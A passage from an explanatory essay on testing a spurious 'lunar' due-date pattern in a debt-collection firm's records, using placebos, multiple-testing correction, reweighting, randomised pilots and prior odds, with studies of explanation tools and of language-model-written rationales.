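Placebos are useful because a standard test can give more false alarms than it should. In simulations by Bariviera and colleagues, a test for weeks with their best return on a Monday gave false alarms in 117 of 1,000 series of pure noise, or 11.7%, when the intended rate was 5%. A firm that ran a faulty test like this only on the moon's cycle might believe the result. If it also ran the test on 20 placebo cycles, it would see too many of them pass.

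Six months of records allow very few useful placebos, though. In 180 days, a 20-day cycle repeats nine times and a 40-day cycle four and a half times. By the same reasoning as for the stock market data, only four or five distinct cycles fit between them. The lunar cycle would therefore have about a 1 in 5 chance of showing the strongest correlation by luck. With 990 days of records, there would be about 25 distinct cycles, and the chance would fall to 1 in 25.

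A lunar pattern caused by payday would also pass this test, because the pay cycle nearly matches the lunar cycle over six months.

The firm can instead test a placebo outcome, something the due date could not have changed because it was fixed beforehand. In the earlier example, 80% of debtors with new-moon dates had a salary when they signed, compared with 20% of the others. The due dates could not have caused this difference, so the two groups must have differed from the start. This check can reveal a confounder that nobody suspected, but only if the firm recorded it or something closely related to it.

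### Correcting for the number of patterns tried

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, 5% becomes 0.0005%, and a correlation has to be about 4.56 standard deviations from zero. For 400 settlements, that means a correlation of at least

4.56 ÷ √400 ≈ 0.23

This is just above the 0.20 or so that the strongest of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach.

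The same reasoning applies to the 200 terms. The lunar term's estimated gain of £12,000 over 100 debts, with a standard error of £5,000, is 2.4 standard errors above zero. That would easily pass a single test (*p* ≈ 0.016), but among 200 independent, worthless terms, one or two would look at least as good by chance. The estimate would have to be about £18,300 to pass after correcting for the number of terms tested.

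Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to find. A true correlation of 0.07, about the largest in the published stock market results, would need 1,600 settlements to have an 80% chance of passing a single planned test, but about 6,000 to have the same chance if it were one of 10,000 correlations tested. It is usually better to choose one candidate using the older records, then test only that candidate on later ones.

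Bonferroni is also too strict when features overlap, as the firm's many date columns do. The firm could instead shuffle the shares paid among the 400 settlements, repeat the whole search and record the strongest correlation. Doing this 1,000 times would show how strong the top correlation tends to be by chance, while preserving the overlaps between columns. If debtors arrived in batches, the firm would have to keep each batch together when shuffling, or the shuffled records would look more varied than the real ones.

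None of this rules out confounders. In the salary example, new-moon debtors paid 76% and the others 64%. If the standard deviation of the share paid is 0.3, that gap is 3.5 standard errors with 400 settlements, so it fails the correction for 10,000 features. With 1,600 settlements it would be 6.9 standard errors and pass, even though the new moon has no effect on payment.

### Adding the day of the month

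If the firm suspects that payday explains the pattern, it can add closeness to payday to the model and see whether the moon's phase still matters. In effect, this compares debtors whose due dates are equally close to payday but fall at different phases of the moon.

The original records contain few comparisons that separate the moon's effect from payday's. If the lunar and payday columns have a correlation of *r*, only 1 − *r*² of the variation in the lunar column is separate from payday. For 180 days centred on the date when the two cycles coincide, *r* is 0.95 and this share is about 10%, so the 400 settlements provide roughly as much information about the moon as 40 would if the cycles were unrelated. The share rises to 37% for a year of records, 67% for 540 days and 100% for 990 days.

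If the moon stops being statistically significant once payday is in the model, that may mean only that the data can't separate their effects, so the firm shouldn't take it as proof that the moon has no effect.

The system can also make the opposite mistake. If it has only rough estimates of each debtor's payday, it will still give most of the weight to the moon. Real pay dates from bank statements would help more than another thousand settlements with estimated dates.

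Controlling for the wrong variable can hide a real effect. Suppose new-moon dates suit a fishing crew because the crew has money then. If the firm controls for each debtor's bank balance on the due date, the benefit of the new moon will seem to disappear, because having money on that day is how the date helps. The firm should control only for facts that were already fixed when it chose the date.

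### Reweighting the cases that match

The optimiser proposes a rule for choosing dates, possibly a different date for each debtor. To evaluate such a rule without relying on the model's own predictions, the firm can use inverse probability weighting. Bastani and colleagues call it the gold standard for records in which chance determined the decisions. The estimate is

average share paid = (1/*n*) × Σ *m*ᵢ*y*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ

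Here *y*ᵢ is the share paid by debtor *i*, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the debtor had the date that the rule recommends and 0 otherwise, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the debtor would get that date. A debtor who had a 1 in 4 chance of getting the date, and got it, counts four times, to stand in for similar debtors who got a different date.

Suppose the firm had set dates by lottery, with a 50% chance of a new-moon date for salaried debtors and 25% for others. The rule recommends new-moon dates for salaried debtors only. Ann and Bob have salaries and Carl doesn't:

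| Debtor | Recommended | Received | Chance of recommended date | Share paid | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | New moon | New moon | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Bob | New moon | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Carl | Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The estimate is (1.60 + 0 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.80. If Bob had also drawn a new-moon date and paid 80%, the estimate would have been 1.33, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. The method is right on average over many lotteries, but any one estimate from a few cases can be far off.

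In the firm's actual records there was no lottery, so it would have to estimate the probabilities. In the salary example, 80 of the 140 salaried debtors and 20 of the 260 others had new-moon dates. Using those proportions, the estimated share paid if everyone had new-moon dates is

(1/400) × [80 × 0.80 ÷ (80/140) + 20 × 0.60 ÷ (20/260)] = 0.67

This is the correct answer. But if the firm hadn't recorded salaries, it would have to use the overall proportion, 100 in 400, for everybody, and the formula would give the misleading 0.76.

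The method also fails if the firm always gave a certain kind of debtor the same date, because there would be no cases with other dates to reweight. Where it applies, it catches model errors that the optimiser has exploited, provided the firm chooses the rule on one set of cases and evaluates it on another. Separate cases are not enough if the firm evaluates the rule with a second model, because both models can be wrong in the same way.

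The main practical problem is noise. If a lottery had spread 400 debtors evenly over 200 terms, the standard error for any one term would be about 54 percentage points. Bastani and colleagues describe a remedy that starts from a model's predictions and uses the matching cases only to correct its errors. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but even with a perfect model the standard error would be about 21 points. Grouping the terms into four broad types would reduce that to about 3 points, but the firm would then learn about each type as a whole rather than the specific term tied to the new moon.

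### A randomised pilot

A randomised pilot deals with unrecorded confounders as well as recorded ones. Once a debtor has agreed to settle, the firm uses a random number to assign either new-moon dates or an ordinary schedule, so neither staff nor the debtor can influence the choice. It then compares all debtors in their assigned groups, including those who later ask for a different date.

The difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose 80% of debtors pay in full now and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 82% with a 5% test. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

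*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02² = 6,400

A more exact calculation gives about 6,000 settlements per group instead of 6,400. The firm signs 800 settlements a year, so filling two groups of 6,400 would take 16 years. With one year's settlements, the smallest rise it could reliably detect is about eight percentage points, from 80% to 88%.

The lunar proposal is easier to test because its predicted effect is large, a rise in the average share paid from 70% to 76%. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the firm needs 16 × 0.3² ÷ 0.06² = 400 debtors in each group, or one year's settlements. A pilot of that size could refute the predicted rise fairly convincingly, but detecting the £4.60 per debt that remained after shrinkage would take about 270,000 debtors in each group.

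Even with random assignment, a pilot run while new moons fall near payday could find a real benefit that wouldn't last once the dates drifted apart. Adding a third group that pays just after payday would help a great deal. If new-moon dates do better than the ordinary schedule but no better than payday dates, the firm should choose payday dates.

The firm should also decide in advance when to look at the results. If it checks them five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

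### Is a missing mechanism reason enough to refuse?

A manager might want to reject the lunar term without testing it because nobody can explain why it would work, and there is a good statistical argument for doing so. Suppose the odds that such a term has a real effect are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks at data. A significant result from a test with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate multiplies those odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. The odds become 16 to 1,000, so the probability of a real effect is still only about 1.6%.

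A second independent success would raise the probability to 20%, and a third to 80%. A stricter test would be more efficient. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% and the same power, it would need a little over twice as many cases as the first test, and one success would raise the probability to 44%.

The pilot may not be worth its cost for a term this unlikely. If the promised £120 per debt were real, it would be worth £960,000 over ten years, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is worth about £960. A pilot with a group of 400 would cost £2,400, at the £6 per debt assumed earlier for administering moving dates. For a term with odds of 1 to 10, such as a new payday schedule, the same calculation gives about £87,000, so the firm should run the pilot.

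The weak point is the figure of 1 to 1,000, because it is a judgement and people are not always good at guessing which patterns will last. The economist Tobias Berg and colleagues found that the digital traces people leave when they shop online, such as their type of device, help predict whether they will default on credit, though few lenders would have thought to ask about them.

In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested whether predictors from academic journals last longer than ones a computer finds by brute force. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, kept those with a *t*-statistic above 2, and matched them to some 200 published predictors over the same periods. They scaled the returns from trading on each predictor to 1% a month in its original period. Afterwards, the published predictors earned an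 average of 0.53% a month and the computer-generated ones 0.51%.

If the mined ratios had all been flukes, their later returns would have averaged about zero. Mining data from 1963 to 1980 also turned up themes, such as companies that invest heavily or issue a lot of shares, decades before academics published them. Theory did not help much. In the June 2024 version of the paper, predictors explained in journals as a reward for risk did worse afterwards than the others. In the December 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues report that only research that does not commit to an explanation shows signs of beating data mining.

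This is strong evidence that a published theory is no guarantee, but it supports the lunar term less than it might seem to. Every ratio in the search came from company accounts, which are obviously connected to what a company is worth. The results show that mining works among promising variables, but it may not work as well among thousands of date columns. The searches also covered far more than six months.

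A pattern can persist and still be of little use to someone who has to act on it. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, measured the alpha of 177 published stock market strategies, meaning each one's return beyond what its exposure to the whole market would explain. After publication, the average alpha was still clearly positive (*t* = 9.43) when they used hindsight to set how much to invest in each strategy, but close to zero (*t* = 0.38) when they used only data from before publication. Investors could still gain by combining many strategies cautiously. The firm faces a similar problem, because it has to decide how far to rely on a pattern before it knows how strong the pattern will be.

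A more basic difference is that lenders and investors can use these predictors without changing anyone's phone or any company's accounts, whereas the firm wants to change the due date.

A missing mechanism is reason enough to refuse a lunar term that rests only on past records, but not to ignore a large randomised trial that has been repeated. Doctors have used many treatments before anyone understood how they worked. Even with such a trial, the firm would have a practical reason to look for the mechanism, because it would then know when the term will stop working. A manager who knew only that the trial had succeeded would keep using the lunar term until payments fell, whereas knowing that the benefit came from payday would lead them to drop it at once.

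### Do explanation tools help?

Software that shows which inputs a model relied on can be used to look for spurious features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether this works when nobody knows what to look for (*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022).

They trained image models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of only one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%. They then tried three kinds of tool. One highlights the parts of an image that influenced the answer, another measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters, and the third lists the most influential training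 images.

The first two kinds of tool could detect a visible signal when the researchers knew about it and tested for it, though the blurred background was hard to detect even then. When the researchers examined only images without the signal, as somebody unaware of it might, none of the tools reliably distinguished flawed models from sound ones.

The highlighting tools also raised false alarms. For the dog photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each highlighted image with one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Images from flawed models scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the tool, but images from sound models that ignored the tag scored between 0.73 and 0.81. Somebody who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that a model was using it when it wasn't.

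They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without an explanation, people gave a flawed model a median rating of 4. With an explanation but no warning about the signal, the median was 3, so the tools made people somewhat more cautious but did not make them reject the model. People using one of the tools also gave a sound model a median rating of 3. Only people who knew about the signal and used the concept tool gave the flawed model a rating of 2.

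The study covers only images, and newer tools may do better. Adebayo and colleagues cite research on text models which found that the usefulness of such tools depended on the task and the type of signal. Where the training data are available, a more convincing method is to change the suspect examples and retrain the model, as Murray and colleagues later did with Tülu 3.

The claims firm has one advantage over a hospital, because its features have names. If a tool ranked "days to nearest new moon" first, a manager would notice immediately. But the model could also learn the same pattern from the week number and the day of the month, and then no column would mention the moon. Even a perfect tool would only show that the model uses the lunar column. Inspecting the model can't show whether new-moon dates make debtors pay, because that depends on how debtors behave.

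### Fluent reasons for random patterns

The firm might also ask a language model why the lunar term works. The model would give an explanation, probably a plausible one, about routines, sleep or the rhythm of household budgets.

Vigen's *spurious scholar*, a satirical website launched in January 2024, shows how little such an answer proves. Vigen correlated 25,156 variables with one another and had a language model write 4,731 research papers, each about a significant result. One paper connects wind power with public library membership, which have a correlation of 0.993. Another connects the number of clerks with the price of gold in London.

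Vigen counts 632,824,336 correlations. That is 25,156 squared, so it includes each pair twice and each variable paired with itself. There are about 316 million distinct pairs. If the variables were independent and the *p*-values correct, about three million of them would be significant at the 1% level by chance. The real number is probably higher because, as Vigen points out, successive years are often not independent, which is the problem Yule described.

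He asked for papers that look real but sound silly, so nobody is likely to believe them. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) produced a more serious version in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. They mined over 30,000 possible predictors of stock returns from company accounts and kept the 95 that passed a demanding set of tests. Language models then wrote several complete papers about each predictor, each with a different theoretical justification. In the working-paper version, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), they mention that some of the supporting literature was imaginary. They warn that generating papers this way could industrialise "HARKing", or hypothesising after the results are known.

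Their signals are much better than Vigen's. *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes an early version with 96 signals, where the tests included different ways of building portfolios and controls for more than 200 known predictors. Many of the patterns may well be real. But different papers explained the same pattern with different theories, and each presented its own as the explanation. Evidence for a pattern is separate from evidence for an explanation of it, and a language model can argue for an explanation without any evidence that the pattern is real.

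A rationale counts as evidence only if it is more likely to appear when the effect is real. A language model that will justify any term on request produces a rationale whether or not the effect is real, so the odds stay at the earlier 1 to 1,000. The firm can check this by asking the model why full-moon dates would work better, without revealing which phase the records favoured. If the answer is as persuasive as the original rationale, neither should affect the decision.

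A rationale can still be useful if it predicts something the firm hasn't looked at yet. Suppose the language model suggests that new-moon dates help because crews who fish at night earn more then. Later settlements should show the benefit among fishing crews but not among office workers. If crews make up 5% of debtors, the firm settles with about 40 crew members a year. If the dates raise the share they pay by ten percentage points, a randomised test would need about 144 crew members in each group, which would take just over seven years.
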